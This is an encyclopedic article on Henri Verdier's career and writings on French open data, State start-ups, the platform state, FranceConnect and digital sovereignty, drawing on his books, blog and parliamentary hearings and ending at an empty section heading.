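# Henri Verdier's blog and public writings on the State, digital power and AI

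## Henri Verdier, his offices and his blog

Henri Verdier, born in Toulouse in 1968, is a French entrepreneur and former senior official who has written since the early 2010s about how digital technology affects the State, the economy and democracy. He ran the French government's open-data office and then the directorate that coordinates the State's computing. From 2018 to 2025 he was France's ambassador for digital affairs, and he now heads the foundation of Inria, the national research institute for computer science. He has also kept a personal blog, henriverdier.com. In much of his writing, he asks whether a State can still build and share its own digital tools or must take what a few very large companies offer. He wrote most of it while working for the French State, so it helps to know which office he held at the time and how much that office allowed him to do.

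### From educational software to government

Verdier studied science and sociology at the École normale supérieure. His first business developed educational software with the publisher Éditions Odile Jacob. According to *Henri Verdier*, a contributor profile on the French book-review site Nonfiction, that work included a strong commitment to La Main à la pâte, a hands-on science programme for schools that he worked on with the physicist Georges Charpak. He joined the media group Lagardère in 2007 to direct innovation, and in 2009 moved to the Institut Télécom, a group of engineering schools, to set up a think tank on the digital future.

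Alongside these jobs he helped found Cap Digital, a "competitiveness cluster", which is a regional association of companies and laboratories that the French State backs to encourage joint innovation. He chaired it from 2008 to January 2013. According to Nonfiction, it comprised 600 companies and 200 laboratories in the Paris region, in fields from video games and animation to robotics, artificial intelligence and online learning. He also co-founded MFG Labs, which applied advanced mathematics to the analysis of social media, with Jean-Michel Lasry, Pierre-Louis Lions and Olivier Guéant. According to the biography in Polytechnique Insights' *Henri Verdier*, he left in 2012, a few months before Havas Media bought the company. At a 2026 hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu* (2026), he mentioned the three companies he had founded while arguing that the State should help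 French firms compete internationally rather than shelter them from competition.

His best-known book also dates from before his time in government. In 2012 he and Nicolas Colin published *L'Âge de la multitude*. They use "multitude" for the many connected people outside organisations whose activity creates value. For example, drivers whose phones report their speed to a navigation app together produce the traffic map that each of them consults. A second edition appeared in 2015, when Verdier was already helping to run an administration. According to *L'âge de la multitude*, La Fonda's reading note on that edition, the book starts from the premise that the digital revolution has already happened and that individuals have understood this better than many of the people who run companies and administrations.

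### The public offices and what they could do

The government created Etalab, its open-data office, in February 2011 and moved it into the secretariat for modernising public action on 31 October 2012, according to a written government reply in the Assemblée nationale. Verdier took charge in January 2013. Open data is data that its holder publishes for anyone to reuse, and in Verdier's writings the holder is mostly a public body. When a transport authority releases its bus timetables as a file, any developer can build a journey planner from them. In December 2013 Verdier's team opened a new version of the national portal, data.gouv.fr, where citizens could also publish data. Polytechnique Insights calls it the first open-data portal in the world to accept contributions from citizens. Etalab worked under the Prime Minister's authority, which must have helped, because most of the data was held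 by ministries that Etalab did not run.

In September 2014 he gained a second post, general data administrator, the equivalent of a chief data officer for the State. According to Etalab's announcement, the administrator could run experiments with data to make public policy more effective, manage public money well and improve services. *Henri Verdier, premier Chief Data Officer du gouvernement français*, an article on the job site LesJeudis, explained that the post also came with a right to know what data the State's administrations and operators held. An official report on Vie publique, the government's public-information site, describes a team of just four people whose task was to bring the whole State into the age of data.

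On 23 September 2015 the Council of Ministers appointed Verdier director of DINSIC, the interministerial directorate for the State's digital and information systems, now called Dinum. He told deputies in 2026 that the directorate leads a network of ministerial IT departments but has no authority over them. It can issue common rules, on security or accessibility for example, and it can suspend a project worth more than 8 million euros if it looks badly designed. It has no say in whom the ministries hire or how they set their budgets. Verdier put its own budget at 50 million euros, against roughly 4 billion a year for the ministerial departments. He said that as director he never knew what the State spent on computing in total, because agencies, large public infrastructures and many small communication projects fell outside his remit.

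The directorate could, however, build things itself, and Verdier used this freedom to launch the State start-ups (*start-up d'État*). Each is a small, autonomous team inside the administration that builds one digital service and tests it with users. For example, a team might give claimants a rough online benefits form within a few months, watch where they get stuck, and rewrite it. The summary of *Quel avenir pour les start-up d'État ?*, a seminar Pezziardi and Verdier gave after both had left the programme, lists the methods as giving officials responsibility, advancing projects in small steps and checking constantly against real use. It acknowledges that these methods sometimes caused tension inside the administration.

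The government named him ambassador for digital affairs by a decree of 24 October 2018, and he took up the post in November. His predecessor, David Martinon, was a career official. Verdier came in as a technologist, and the trade publication Contexte headlined a profile of him "a geek at the Quai d'Orsay", after the foreign ministry's address. A review of the post by a French think tank, Renaissance Numérique's *Quel ambassadeur pour le numérique en 2025 ?* (2025), sets out the mission letter of June 2019. It gave him four fields:

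- the international security of cyberspace;
- the governance of the internet;
- human rights, democratic values and the French language online;
- the influence of French digital companies.

An ambassador of this kind negotiates for France on a subject instead of representing it in one country. He can propose, persuade and build coalitions, but he cannot legislate. Renaissance Numérique also observes that States are in the minority in some of the bodies that govern the internet, and that their envoys have no obvious legitimacy there. In June 2025 Verdier's team had seven full-time equivalents, including him. Denmark, a far smaller country, had twelve people in Copenhagen and another office in Silicon Valley. Even so, France helped set up a network of European digital ambassadors in these years, and Verdier led a working group on the global governance of AI ahead of the Paris summit of February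 2025.

Since October 2025, Verdier has been director general of the Inria Foundation. The job gives him no public authority over digital policy and leaves him freer to comment. When he appeared before the deputies in March 2026, he said he was speaking from his past and present posts but not on Inria's behalf.

### The blog and the texts around it

Inventaire's *Henri Verdier*, an entry in a collaborative book catalogue, lists the blog as his official website. In June 2018, while he still directed DINSIC, Verdier published a post there in French on the future of public administration, "Pour une administration libérée" ("For a liberated administration"). On 31 October 2018, a week after the decree that made him an ambassador, a user of the free-software community site LinuxFr shared the post in *Henri Verdier sur sa vision du futur de l'administration* (volts, 2018), with tags including "bureaucracy",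 "bullshit jobs" and "liberated administration". The tags show how one reader interpreted the post and should not be taken as Verdier's own vocabulary.

Most of the evidence of his ideas comes from outside the blog. He has written three books, each with a different co-author: *L'Âge de la multitude* with Colin, *Des startups d'État à l'État plateforme* (2017) with Pierre Pezziardi, who led the State start-up project at DINSIC, and *Le Business de la haine* (2022), on social networks and democracy, with Jean-Louis Missika. Other sources include articles, press interviews, official reports and at least three parliamentary hearings at which he spoke at length. Some of these texts are better evidence than others.

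Verdier comes closest to speaking for himself in his blog posts, because he chose their subjects and signed them alone. But he was a serving official for most of the period, and French public servants have a duty of reserve that limits how openly they may criticise the government they work for. If a 2018 post doesn't mention a minister's decision, that is poor evidence that he agreed with it.

Verdier wrote the three books with a different co-author each time, and outsiders cannot tell who contributed which sentence. An idea that appears in only one book may have come from the co-author, but one that appears in all three is much more likely to be Verdier's.

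Other people set the agenda in the hearings. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu* (2014) records him answering a commission on rights and freedoms in the digital age, two weeks after he became general data administrator, in a session on open data and whether public data should be free of charge. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu* (2018) records his appearance before the finance committee, as director of DINSIC, in a session on modernising the State. By March 2026, when he testified under oath at the hearing that opened an inquiry into France's digital dependencies, he no longer held a government post. He was blunter as a result, though he was also recalling events from a decade earlier. He told the deputies that he had run the directorate for six years, but he ran it for only three. The figure is correct only if it includes Etalab. His testimony is therefore excellent evidence of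 what he thought in 2026, but somewhat weaker evidence of what he knew or believed in 2016.

Four months into the DINSIC job, Verdier gave an interview to the magazine Acteurs publics. The headline, *Henri Verdier : “La Dinsic est armée pour éviter à un grand projet…”* (Moreaux, 2016), quotes him as saying that the directorate was equipped to keep a big State IT project from going wrong. Ten years later he called its powers limited. The two statements are compatible, since a power to stop bad projects is real but narrow. The change in emphasis may still reflect his position, because a new director has reasons to stress what the directorate can do, while a former one is free to stress its limits.

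Of his own writings, official reports need the most caution as evidence of his views, because he writes them for an office, often with others. In 2016 he co-chaired a Franco-British report on the data economy with Nigel Shadbolt, co-founder of the Open Data Institute, and its conclusions had to suit two governments. Texts by people around him are even less direct evidence. *Des barbelés sur la prairie Internet* (2020), a paper on the foreign ministry's website, presents shared digital resources as "levers of sovereignty". Verdier was working in that ministry at the time and has made a similar case. This shows that the idea was current there, but it is not enough to attribute the paper to him.

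Quotations also get separated from their sources. Wikimédia France's *Les communs numériques* (2021), a memo from the association that supports Wikipedia in France, quotes Verdier as writing in 2016 that collaborative projects are often "the last rampart" against the platforms of the American giants, but doesn't name the publication. The quotation is good evidence of his view in 2016, but it doesn't show that he published it on his blog.

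### The vocabulary

The *digital giants* are the few very large technology companies, mostly American, whose services others depend on. French writers often call them GAFA (Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon) or Gafam, which adds Microsoft. A hotel that gets most of its guests through Google's search results depends on a digital giant, even if it has never signed a contract with one.

*Digital sovereignty* is the ability of a country, or of Europe, to make its own choices about the technology it depends on. A hospital has this ability on a small scale if it can move its patient records to another supplier when the first one doubles its price. In remarks to deputies in 2020, quoted by Renaissance Numérique, Verdier included deciding one's own privacy rules, industrial policy and cybersecurity doctrine, and barring certain suppliers. He did not mean self-sufficiency, and in 2026 he said that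 absolute independence does not exist, even for the United States.

*Open source* software is software whose code anyone may read, use, change and share. For example, a programmer who finds a fault in the Firefox web browser can look up the code responsible and propose a repair.

A *digital commons* is a digital resource, such as Wikipedia or Linux, that a community produces and manages for shared use. In *The digital commons*, Verdier and Murciano (2016) start from the economists' definition of a common good as rival and non-exclusive. "Rival" means that one person's use leaves less for the next, and "non-exclusive" means that nobody can easily keep others out. A fishing ground fits this definition because each boat's catch leaves fewer fish for the others, but an encyclopedia article does not, because reading it doesn't use it up. Verdier and Murciano therefore find the definition unsatisfactory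 for immaterial goods, and describe the digital commons as new ways for a community to administer an information resource.

The part about administration distinguishes a commons from open data and open source. A ministry can publish a file, or a company can publish its code, and still make every decision about it. Wikimédia France insists that a public resource becomes a commons only when its governance is also open. The State can also contribute to a commons it does not govern. In 2016, for example, the national mapping institute, IGN, signed an agreement that let volunteers trace from its aerial photographs for OpenStreetMap, a map of the world that anyone can edit.

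The *platform state* (*État plateforme*) is a State that supplies shared data, software and rules on which public bodies, firms and citizens can build services. In 2026 Verdier illustrated it with payments in India, which he called a successful version of what he had advocated years before. The Indian State requires all banks to offer free programming interfaces, or APIs, which are standard ways for one piece of software to use another. More than 600 private companies build competing payment services on top of these APIs. Customers can choose among the services because they all connect to the banks in the same way. Verdier told the deputies that Google has most of the market but cannot disconnect its competitors, because it owns neither the data nor the infrastructure. He also described the arrangement as cheap, because the State contributes a set of interfaces and a design, with no large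 data centres behind them.

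## Writings on the platform state and studies of what was built

The title of Verdier's June 2018 blog post, "Pour une administration libérée", echoes the "liberated company", a management idea in which employees decide how to do their work. Verdier argued against bureaucracy at the March 2020 seminar he gave with Pezziardi, where he remarked that graduates of the elite civil-service school were starting to see that liberated companies were more than a utopia.

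In the seminar record by Pezziardi and Verdier, Verdier argued that a strict chain of command made sense when France built its administrative hierarchy in the early nineteenth century. Much of the population could barely read, information was scarce and expensive, and nobody could coordinate quickly at a distance. He thought this chain of command had lost its justification now that most citizens are educated and can coordinate in real time, and he blamed the impersonal administration that remains for much of the distrust and despair in France. He wanted to give teams more freedom and check their work afterwards, instead of making them seek approval at every step.

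He gave the example of the armed forces ministry, which took a year to hire civilian contract staff and asked his team for software to speed this up. The team found 17 steps in the process. At half of them, nobody had rejected a candidate in the previous year. The team halved the delay by removing those steps, before writing any code.

Both men acknowledged that hierarchy protects some things. Pezziardi said that an agency paying a billion euros a month to unemployed people has good reason to distrust a lone innovator's risky idea. Verdier told deputies in 2018 that recruitment by competitive examination guarantees equal access to public jobs. He objected to the balance between protection and results, since public procurement rules, for example, aim to make fraud impossible but do little to get the State the best purchase.

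### From the multitude to shared tools

Verdier took the idea of the platform state from his study of companies. In 2020 he recalled that he and Colin had written *L'Âge de la multitude* to show how coherent and powerful the big technology firms' ecosystems were. These firms supply tools that outsiders build on and capture part of the resulting innovation. Verdier joined the government in 2013 convinced that the State should adopt the same strategy.

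The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 05* (2014) shows how Verdier moved from firms to the State. He credited two Americans, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly and the open-government specialist Beth Noveck, with asking how the energy that had produced Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap could serve public purposes. They answered that a State should become a platform, so that people could extend what it does. Those people would usually need data first, but they might also need models, code or computing power.

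By February 2018 he was describing this as a plan for the State's own computing. At a hearing that month, according to the Assemblée nationale's record, he said that the winners of the digital revolution were those who had opened their resources so that many others could innovate with them. He named O'Reilly's essay *Government as a Platform* as the source of the French term, and thought "public action" translated "government" better than "State" did, because it would include local authorities. He also liked to cite the fire service, where 200,000 volunteers work alongside a few tens of thousands of professionals. That comparison makes his case look somewhat stronger than it is, because volunteer firefighters work within a chain of command, while a company that uses public data answers to nobody in the administration.

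Each ministry had kept its systems closed to the others for fear that outsiders would break something or discover errors. Verdier wanted ministries to build small modules that any administration could reuse. The oldest of the State's shared interfaces, API Entreprise, gives administrations about fifteen facts about a company, such as its registration and whether it has paid its social contributions. Two people wrote it in a year, and by 2018 sixty administrations used it, replacing 15 million paper documents annually. When a deputy objected that none of the business owners she met had heard of it, Verdier replied that they didn't need to, as long as officials stopped asking them for papers. He conceded that they might not have noticed yet, because the 15 million documents were part of "an ocean" of a billion. On that rough figure, the interface had removed about 1.5% of the paperwork.

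Outsiders could also build on the platform. The public employment agency, Pôle emploi, ran a catalogue called the Emploi Store, which listed 311 services for jobseekers. The administration had created about fifteen of them. The agency set a few rules, including a ban on charging jobseekers.

Verdier also wanted the State to supply such tools because the alternative was to depend on private ones. The prefecture of Savoie, in the Alps, had built a road-information site that was especially useful when it snowed. The site relied on a Google interface whose terms allowed 25,000 uses a day. It became so popular that it exceeded the limit, and it went down just before the Christmas holidays. The prefecture's developers had carelessly missed the clause, but the case shows how terms set by a private company can interrupt a public service.

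### Small teams

Verdier's 2017 book with Pezziardi, *Des startups d'État à l'État plateforme*, links this architecture to a way of working, as its title indicates. The two men explained the link in seminars. When Verdier first proposed opening the State's systems through interfaces, colleagues lectured him on governance and dynamic architecture. His team instead asked the head of INSEE, the statistics office, for only the data one online-forms service needed. This was much easier to grant, and other services could then reuse the result. According to Verdier, the State's main interfaces all grew from components that State start-ups had designed.

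Pezziardi gave the start-ups three rules. The first was to look for people who had run into a problem and would keep working on it, instead of collecting ideas. The second was to give that person a dedicated team, usually for six months, and let them put a working prototype online without first negotiating with the legal or IT department. The third was to keep improving the service after its launch. For example, *Mes-aides*, a site that estimated which social benefits a person could claim, at first did not work for self-employed people in the overseas territories. The team fixed that, then added farm workers, then the special rules for Mayotte.

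Verdier contrasted this method with large public IT projects, in which officials far from the work write specifications and find out years later whether anyone wants the result. His example was the personal medical record, which cost 150 million euros over eight years. Doctors had to use fifteen minutes of a consultation on it and got nothing in return. In 2018 he said that a team could always produce a first usable version in under six months and for less than 200,000 euros, however complex the goal.

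The start-up Verdier and Pezziardi cited most was La Bonne Boîte ("the right firm"). *Des start-up d'État pour transformer en souplesse l'Administration* (Pezziardi and Verdier, 2016) traces it to a Pôle emploi employee in Hayange, a small town in Lorraine. Only about 20% of hires follow a job advertisement, yet the agency organised its work around advertisements. The employee wanted to predict which local firms would soon recruit, so that jobseekers could write to them directly. The team couldn't use the best data because of tax secrecy, so it used the declarations that employers file before hiring someone. Verdier said the predictions were 80% reliable. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for six months.

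La Bonne Boîte is also one of the few start-ups for which Verdier cited a measured outcome. He told the deputies in 2018 that the rate of return to work at six months improved by 10% among people who had been given the site's address by Pôle emploi, a result he called satisfactory but still small. By 2020 Pezziardi was citing 12% and attributing it to advisers' regular use of the site. Neither man described the comparison group in any detail, so the figures support a modest benefit at most.

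### Why open the data and the code

In 2014 Verdier gave the deputies three reasons for publishing State data: democracy, innovation and the efficiency of the State. He was cautious about the democratic benefit because, he said, an administration will not volunteer its most embarrassing information, and France had needed separate authorities to oversee campaign accounts and politicians' interests. He expected more from citizens using the data to support their arguments. After the interior ministry published a map of road accidents, local associations used it in discussions with town halls about road layouts.

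On innovation, he thought the fashion for start-ups hid much of the benefit. Two engineers, working unpaid, had taken five months to build Handimap, which plans wheelchair routes in two French cities. They could not have done so if they had needed to survey the streets first.

His strongest argument may be the one about the State's own efficiency, because the waste was easy to see. The housing ministry had to buy a database of property prices every year, although the State already held the information in several places. The State also had four databases of postal addresses, all closed and incomplete, with errors. Etalab worked with OpenStreetMap's volunteers to build an open one. In three months, with less than 100,000 euros of public money, they covered 80% of addresses, roughly as many as the existing databases. Most of the entries came from the land registry, and citizens supplied 2 million.

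Some agencies wanted to keep selling their data. Verdier called the sale of raw data a "stupid" business model, because it discouraged people who might find new uses for the data. Mohammed Adnène Trojette, an auditor who testified beside him, had found that all such sales brought in 35 million euros in 2012, a third less than in 2010, and that public bodies paid 4.5 million of this. Verdier accepted charges where a costly database needs constant updating and heavy users can pay for it. He also saw merit in "share-alike" licences, which require users to return improvements to the common pool or pay. He had seen the mapping institute, IGN, sell its maps to Google for 14 million euros, after which Google announced that it could update them without IGN.

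Verdier admitted that, despite case studies and good evidence in fields such as weather and mapping, no study had yet linked open data to growth in the whole economy. He was more dismissive of concerns about privacy. Philippe Aigrain, a member of the commission, warned that harmless files can become sensitive when combined. Verdier called this a sophism, arguing that the fault lay with whoever had let the personal data onto the web. Assigning blame, however, doesn't reduce the risk for the person whose data someone has pieced together. Verdier was more cautious about health records, where he accepted that anonymity was hard to guarantee and supported keeping the data on the State's own server.

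His case for open code was more practical. Pezziardi rebuilt the data.gouv.fr portal from an open-source core with two developers in six months, and Verdier said in 2020 that this cut its running costs by a factor of ten. OpenFisca expresses French tax and benefit rules as open code and is used in benefit simulators. The Assemblée nationale can also use it to test a proposed tax reform, so that deputies and the government argue from the same calculations. The day before the 2018 hearing, DINSIC published a list of 138 free programs recommended to administrations.

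### FranceConnect, step by step

FranceConnect, a login button for public websites, shows how the parts work together. Suppose a parent wants to enrol a child in the school canteen online. On the town's website, she can log in with her town account or click the button. If she clicks, she chooses from a list of accounts she may already hold elsewhere. The Ministère de l'Intérieur (2023) mentions the tax office, the health insurance service Ameli and the post office among the providers of digital identities. She enters her password on the chosen provider's page and returns to the town's site, which receives her verified name and date of birth but not her password. The Ville de Niort, which adopted the button as one way to log in, describes this as delegating identity checks to trusted third parties.

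Administrations can also exchange documents this way. If the canteen's price depends on income, the town can get the figure from the tax office so that the parent doesn't have to provide a photocopy. In its *Recommandations pour la sécurisation de la mise en œuvre du protocole OpenID*, ANSSI, the State's cybersecurity agency, gives taxable income and proof of address as examples of what organisations share under OpenID Connect, the open protocol that FranceConnect uses. Verdier's own example was *mesdroitssociaux*, a portal for social rights. When a user logs in with FranceConnect and gives permission, the portal gathers her information from about a dozen social agencies. It then uses OpenFisca's rules to identify benefits she has never claimed. The portal took a few months to build and cost less than 2 million euros.

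With FranceConnect, the State supplies the login button and the common rules, while other bodies verify users' identities and design the services. At the 2018 hearing, the deputy Daniel Labaronne recalled that as a mayor he had needed a year to put a canteen portal online. Verdier replied that FranceConnect would now spare towns from checking parents' identities, and that within two years a public payment system would let them collect parents' payments without an agreement with a bank. Towns would still have to build the portal. Three million people were already using FranceConnect on 300 sites, and Verdier expected 10 million by the end of the year.

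### An observer among the designers

The sociologist Marie Alauzen observed the development of FranceConnect. The secretariat for modernising public action, which housed Verdier's directorate, had recruited her to write a thesis on the State's digital modernisation. Université Laval's *Comment accéder à l'État plateforme?*, a summary of her study, reports that she spent about 60 half-days observing in the secretariat's offices, talked informally with the people involved, and collected emails, technical notes and public documents.

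Alauzen (2019), in *L'État plateforme et l'identification numérique des usagers*, concludes that the platform state acquired two characteristics during this work, digital sovereignty and ease of use. Both emerged as the designers solved problems that looked purely technical or legal, such as choosing a protocol and defining what counts as a person's identity. They built their own interface instead of using a Facebook or Google login, partly because American law can oblige a US company to hand over data wherever its servers are. They also collected little data and kept a record of exchanges. For ease of use, they tried to reduce the work of filling in forms and proving one's situation.

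This supports Verdier's claim that FranceConnect was partly about sovereignty, and shows that the claim affected the design. Alauzen also found that once the button was running, its designers spent their time on maintenance, such as updating protocols, passing on know-how and settling who was responsible for a bug. Verdier's speeches rarely dwell on this work, though a shared component that hundreds of sites rely on needs a great deal of it. Alauzen's position gave her unusual access to the designers but much less to the people trying to log in at home, and the main criticism of the platform state concerns those users.

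### Who fills in the form

In October 2017 the government announced that it would put all administrative procedures online by 2022. Mazet (2019), in *Vers l'État plateforme*, objected that people already had to go online to apply for some benefits or to register as unemployed, and that this broke the principle of equality before the public service. Gardenier and Fleurdorge (2025), in *Comprendre la dématérialisation de l'accès aux droits*, go further and describe online forms as unpaid work, because users now enter the information that officials used to enter, much as shoppers scan their own groceries at a self-service till. They argue that the state makes real savings because users do this work, and cite 5,800 posts cut at the tax administration in 2022.

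The people who most need the benefits are often the least able to do this work. Gardenier and Fleurdorge cite a report to the Senate in which 90% of graduates regularly used online procedures, compared with 30% of people with no qualifications. Those who cannot manage turn to associations or pay a private intermediary. The State has funded training and local advisers. But in *Dématérialisation de l'accès aux droits*, Gardenier (2025) argues that it designed this help as a temporary measure to raise people's skills, although the need is lasting and partly one for social work.

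Some of this criticism concerns putting paperwork online, a policy Verdier had never defended. In 2016 he insisted that digital transformation was something different. He said that a bank handles nothing but data, yet everyone knows it isn't a digital company, while Tesla is one although it makes cars. A platform that fetches documents automatically also leaves users with less to fill in. But the same government pursued both policies at once, and FranceConnect connects the sites that Gardenier and Fleurdorge describe. It saves work only for people who can log in. Tréguer, who lists the 2017 book among works on the "start-up" State, sees automation and job cuts as the main substance of the programme. That fairly describes the budget plans, though Verdier himself was asking for more engineers.

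Verdier had answered an early form of the objection at the 2018 hearing. One deputy reminded him that 13 million French people had difficulty with digital tools. Another complained that a prefecture had moved its procedures online and left town halls to enter the data and help the public. Verdier agreed that the danger existed and asked whether moving a problem solves it. His directorate had blocked a project the year before because local authorities could not easily have connected to it. He believed the platform strategy avoided part of the difficulty.

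He also told the deputies about a young man he had overheard in the metro. The man's adviser at Pôle emploi had supported his request for two training courses, but the computer system had rejected it because the courses overlapped by two hours. It saddened Verdier that everyone seemed resigned to this. He wanted the official at the counter to be able to overrule every system, and he recommended Ken Loach's film *I, Daniel Blake* to anyone who wanted to see what could go wrong. This is a serious answer to rigid software, but it requires a counter with an official behind it, and his directorate had no power to keep counters open. When asked about money for digital inclusion, he said he did not know whether the government would earmark any.

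### What became of the start-ups

In 2016 Verdier said the real danger was that the start-ups would show a better method "at the periphery" of the big issues. One of them, La Bonne Formation, had already stalled. It showed jobseekers how often each training course led to a job, but the team stopped the test because not all the regions agreed to it and its search for funding was right only 90% of the time.

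By 2020 Pezziardi estimated that about 20% of the start-ups had closed early. Others survived in a form he disliked. Two and a half people had run Mes-aides, for example, but the *mesdroitssociaux* portal that took over its ideas and code had a budget of 3 million euros and three layers of contractors. Two years earlier Verdier had presented this same portal to the deputies as a model of the platform state. It reused shared components cheaply, as Verdier wanted, but it lost the small team that kept improving the service, which mattered most to Pezziardi.

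At the 2020 seminar, two young State engineers, Victor Dyseryn and Adrien Facon, said that after seven years and 110 start-ups, even insiders struggled to name success stories. They added that, without a market, nobody had agreed on what success meant. In the incubator of the social ministries, 95% of the start-ups were still under construction, some after more than two years. Meanwhile, the ordinary IT departments had learned from the start-ups' method, and the tax administration had used it to develop five services in the previous year.

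Pezziardi partly accepted the criticism. He said the original incubator had clear stages for its projects, but that newer ones had adopted the language of purpose and impact more readily than autonomy and continuous improvement. He still held to the underlying idea. Two years later, *Déconfiner l'administration* (Houzel and Pezziardi, 2022) argued that the administration can change if it has clear objectives and is left free to act.

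In 2016, Verdier had wanted to "inoculate" public authority with the virus of the digital revolution. His reply was more modest. He said that the State was already changing and that the start-ups, as one ingredient among many, were speeding up the change. The tax administration's five services fit that account, but they also make a separate network of start-ups harder to justify, unless the IT departments would drop the method without outside pressure.

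## Writings and testimony on digital giants, sovereignty and democracy

After becoming ambassador in November 2018, Verdier stopped building software for the State and started arguing, often abroad, about the companies it depended on. None of his known texts on that subject is a blog post, since the June 2018 post predates the appointment and deals with the administration. He gave his views in two hearings at the Assemblée nationale, on 15 October 2020 and 10 March 2026, and in an interview and a book on social networks in early 2022. He also wrote a chapter on sovereignty with Siegrid Henry for a volume that CIRIEC France (2025), a research association on the public economy, published while he was still ambassador. The deputy Philippe Latombe questioned him at both hearings, first as rapporteur of a mission on digital sovereignty and then as chair of the inquiry into France's digital dependencies,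 so Verdier answered some of the same questions twice.

### Sovereignty as room for manoeuvre

According to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Henri Verdier* (2020), Verdier proposed that countries seek control over their digital life through "strategic autonomy", the freedom to make their own choices. He rejected both shutting a country behind a firewall and trying to dominate everyone else. He saw a diplomatic advantage in strategic autonomy, because France's autonomy takes nothing away from Germany's or Spain's. France could also offer the idea to partners in Africa and Latin America.

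Verdier admitted that France had perhaps too often invoked sovereignty to defend struggling companies close to those in power, or out of a protectionist impulse. In 2026 he recalled how other Europeans had reacted to French talk of sovereignty when he started as ambassador. Northern countries, attached to free expression, suspected a "Bonapartist" temptation. Former Eastern bloc countries did not want to upset the United States, which they credited with their liberation, and countries on the Atlantic coast wanted to protect their trade with it. French diplomats learned to say "strategic autonomy" or "self-determination" instead of "sovereignty".

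The 2020 definition was thus partly worded for nervous allies, but Verdier kept its substance after he left government. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Henri Verdier* (2026), he said the aim was to increase France's "degrees of freedom". His example was a large contract for cloud services (computing rented in someone else's data centres) that was about to go out to tender when he took over DINSIC in 2015. He had found out that no French company would bid. He tried unsuccessfully to add a clause requiring a test, before signature, that the State could leave the chosen supplier within fifteen days.

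The clause would have applied equally to a French supplier. In 2020 Verdier said that French capital does not guarantee autonomy, because the technology or the law can still trap a customer. In 2026 he said that replacing an American monopoly with a French one only changes "the nationality of the tyrant". He considered a market with a hundred suppliers competing fairly a healthy form of sovereignty.

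### From changed terms to cut-off services

In 2020 Verdier worried mostly about commercial dependence. He told the deputies that the developers of 90% of smartphone applications had accepted the terms of Apple and of Google's Android, and often those of Google Maps, PayPal or Facebook's login service. Any of these companies can change its terms overnight. He added that they always know more than the start-up that built the application, so the start-up has no chance of reversing the balance of power. He also said that a country that someone can "unplug" at will is not sovereign, but he gave no example of this.

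By 2026, Verdier could cite the case of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court whom President Trump had sanctioned. Verdier said the United States had first designed these sanctions for use against the terrorist group Daesh. Guillou lost access to Amazon, Uber and Netflix overnight. He also lost some French services, because a company subject to American law, such as PayPal, was involved in the supply or payment chain. About half a dozen of the court's judges were in the same position.

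The case shows that the danger is real but supports only part of Verdier's programme. French software would not have helped Guillou much if the shops still took payment through an American company. Verdier mentioned mainly legal remedies. The European Union has a "blocking" regulation against foreign sanctions, which it had not used for the judges, and governments could at least ask European companies not to comply overzealously.

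His list of dependencies had also grown. He told the inquiry that the American giants lay nearly 80% of new undersea cables. Figures for altitudes and tides rely on geodesy, the measurement of the Earth's shape, which depends on an American infrastructure that has gone almost ten years without funding. He also worried about who keeps the profits when digital companies enter an industry. He cited a French health agency's report on Deliveroo's couriers, who take their instructions from an algorithm and whose hourly pay had fallen by 35% in two years. He feared that whole French companies would become subcontractors in the same way. Deliveroo began as a British company, so this example concerns the power of platforms in general more than American power.

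Verdier attributed the change to politics. In January 2022 he was still optimistic about Washington. He told the American think tank CEPA, in the interview *Defending a Gallic Vision of Digital Sovereignty*, that the two sides had started to converge after the attack on the US Capitol and that the Biden administration was returning to multilateral work. In 2026 he told the deputies that the big technology companies had been calmly preparing one set of terms for Europe and another for the United States. Then, in his account, a few libertarian billionaires, including Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, financed Trump's campaign in return for the choice of J.D. Vance as vice-president. He offered no evidence of this bargain. He also cited a threat that Vance had made publicly, that the United States might leave NATO if Europe fined an American social network. Verdier thought the United States was unlikely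 to leave, but he concluded that a commercial dispute could now bring retaliation in any field.

Having left government, he was also freer to be blunt, and in 2026 he described an American monopoly as an avowed opponent of democracy.

### What the State should build, buy and regulate

At the 2020 hearing, Verdier presented French diplomacy's definition of sovereignty at the time, which he credited to the foreign minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian. Under that definition, a sovereign country needed cybersecurity, the capacity to invent, the power to set rules that others adopt, and some control over the resources on which its companies build. In 2026 he listed four levers: supporting start-ups, promoting national integration, strengthening regulation and encouraging open standards.

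In 2020 Verdier warned the deputies that other witnesses might confuse sovereignty with a vertically integrated French industry, in which national companies control every stage of production. But six years later he said such integration could suit some sectors, as it does in defence, as long as the State stayed firm about monopolies. He also thought preferential public purchasing could help French cloud companies, which he judged technically comparable to the best in the world but weaker at selling. He opposed sheltering companies from competition, but did not say how much preference would amount to that.

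Verdier argued that an organisation no longer knows how to buy once it has lost the ability to produce for itself. He said that ministerial IT departments spend 2 billion euros a year, half their budget, on licences from companies such as Microsoft, SAP and Oracle. He had seen departments of almost a thousand people with two developers, and bills twenty times too high. He thought the State should be able to produce an alternative when suppliers' offers were poor, though he did not want it to become a cloud operator.

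His example was Tchap, a messaging service for public officials that he helped launch. It costs 11 cents per official per year, while the best outside offer in his time was 20 euros, about 180 times as much. Verdier conceded that the comparison was "not completely honest", because it set an offer about ten years old against a now well-established service. He said the gap at the time was closer to tenfold.

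He was more worried about purchases that a buyer cannot reverse. Under oath, he said he had always thought it a mistake for the DGSI, France's domestic intelligence service, to use software from the American company Palantir. He had not been involved in the decision, and officials had assured him that the sensitive data was kept on machines with no network connection. He was willing to believe them, but he was still concerned that Palantir lets a customer store a hundred times more data than before and so becomes indispensable. If the company then raised its prices, the service could no longer do the work without it.

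Verdier wanted regulation at the European level because of the size of the market. In his account, Google closed its news service in Spain when Spain tried to make it pay newspapers, and hinted that it would do the same in Germany when a similar law was considered there. When the whole European Union adopted the rule, Google started paying. In 2020 he also said that California, Mexico and India were imitating the GDPR, the European data-protection law, to varying degrees.

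The Digital Services Act requires platforms to account for how they handle harmful content, and the Digital Markets Act limits what the dominant platforms may do to competitors. In 2026 Verdier still admired both laws, which he called "magnificent", but he no longer knew whether they could withstand a determined American government. He told the deputies that enforcing them would take courage and might mean accepting retaliation.

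### A map that nobody can reprice

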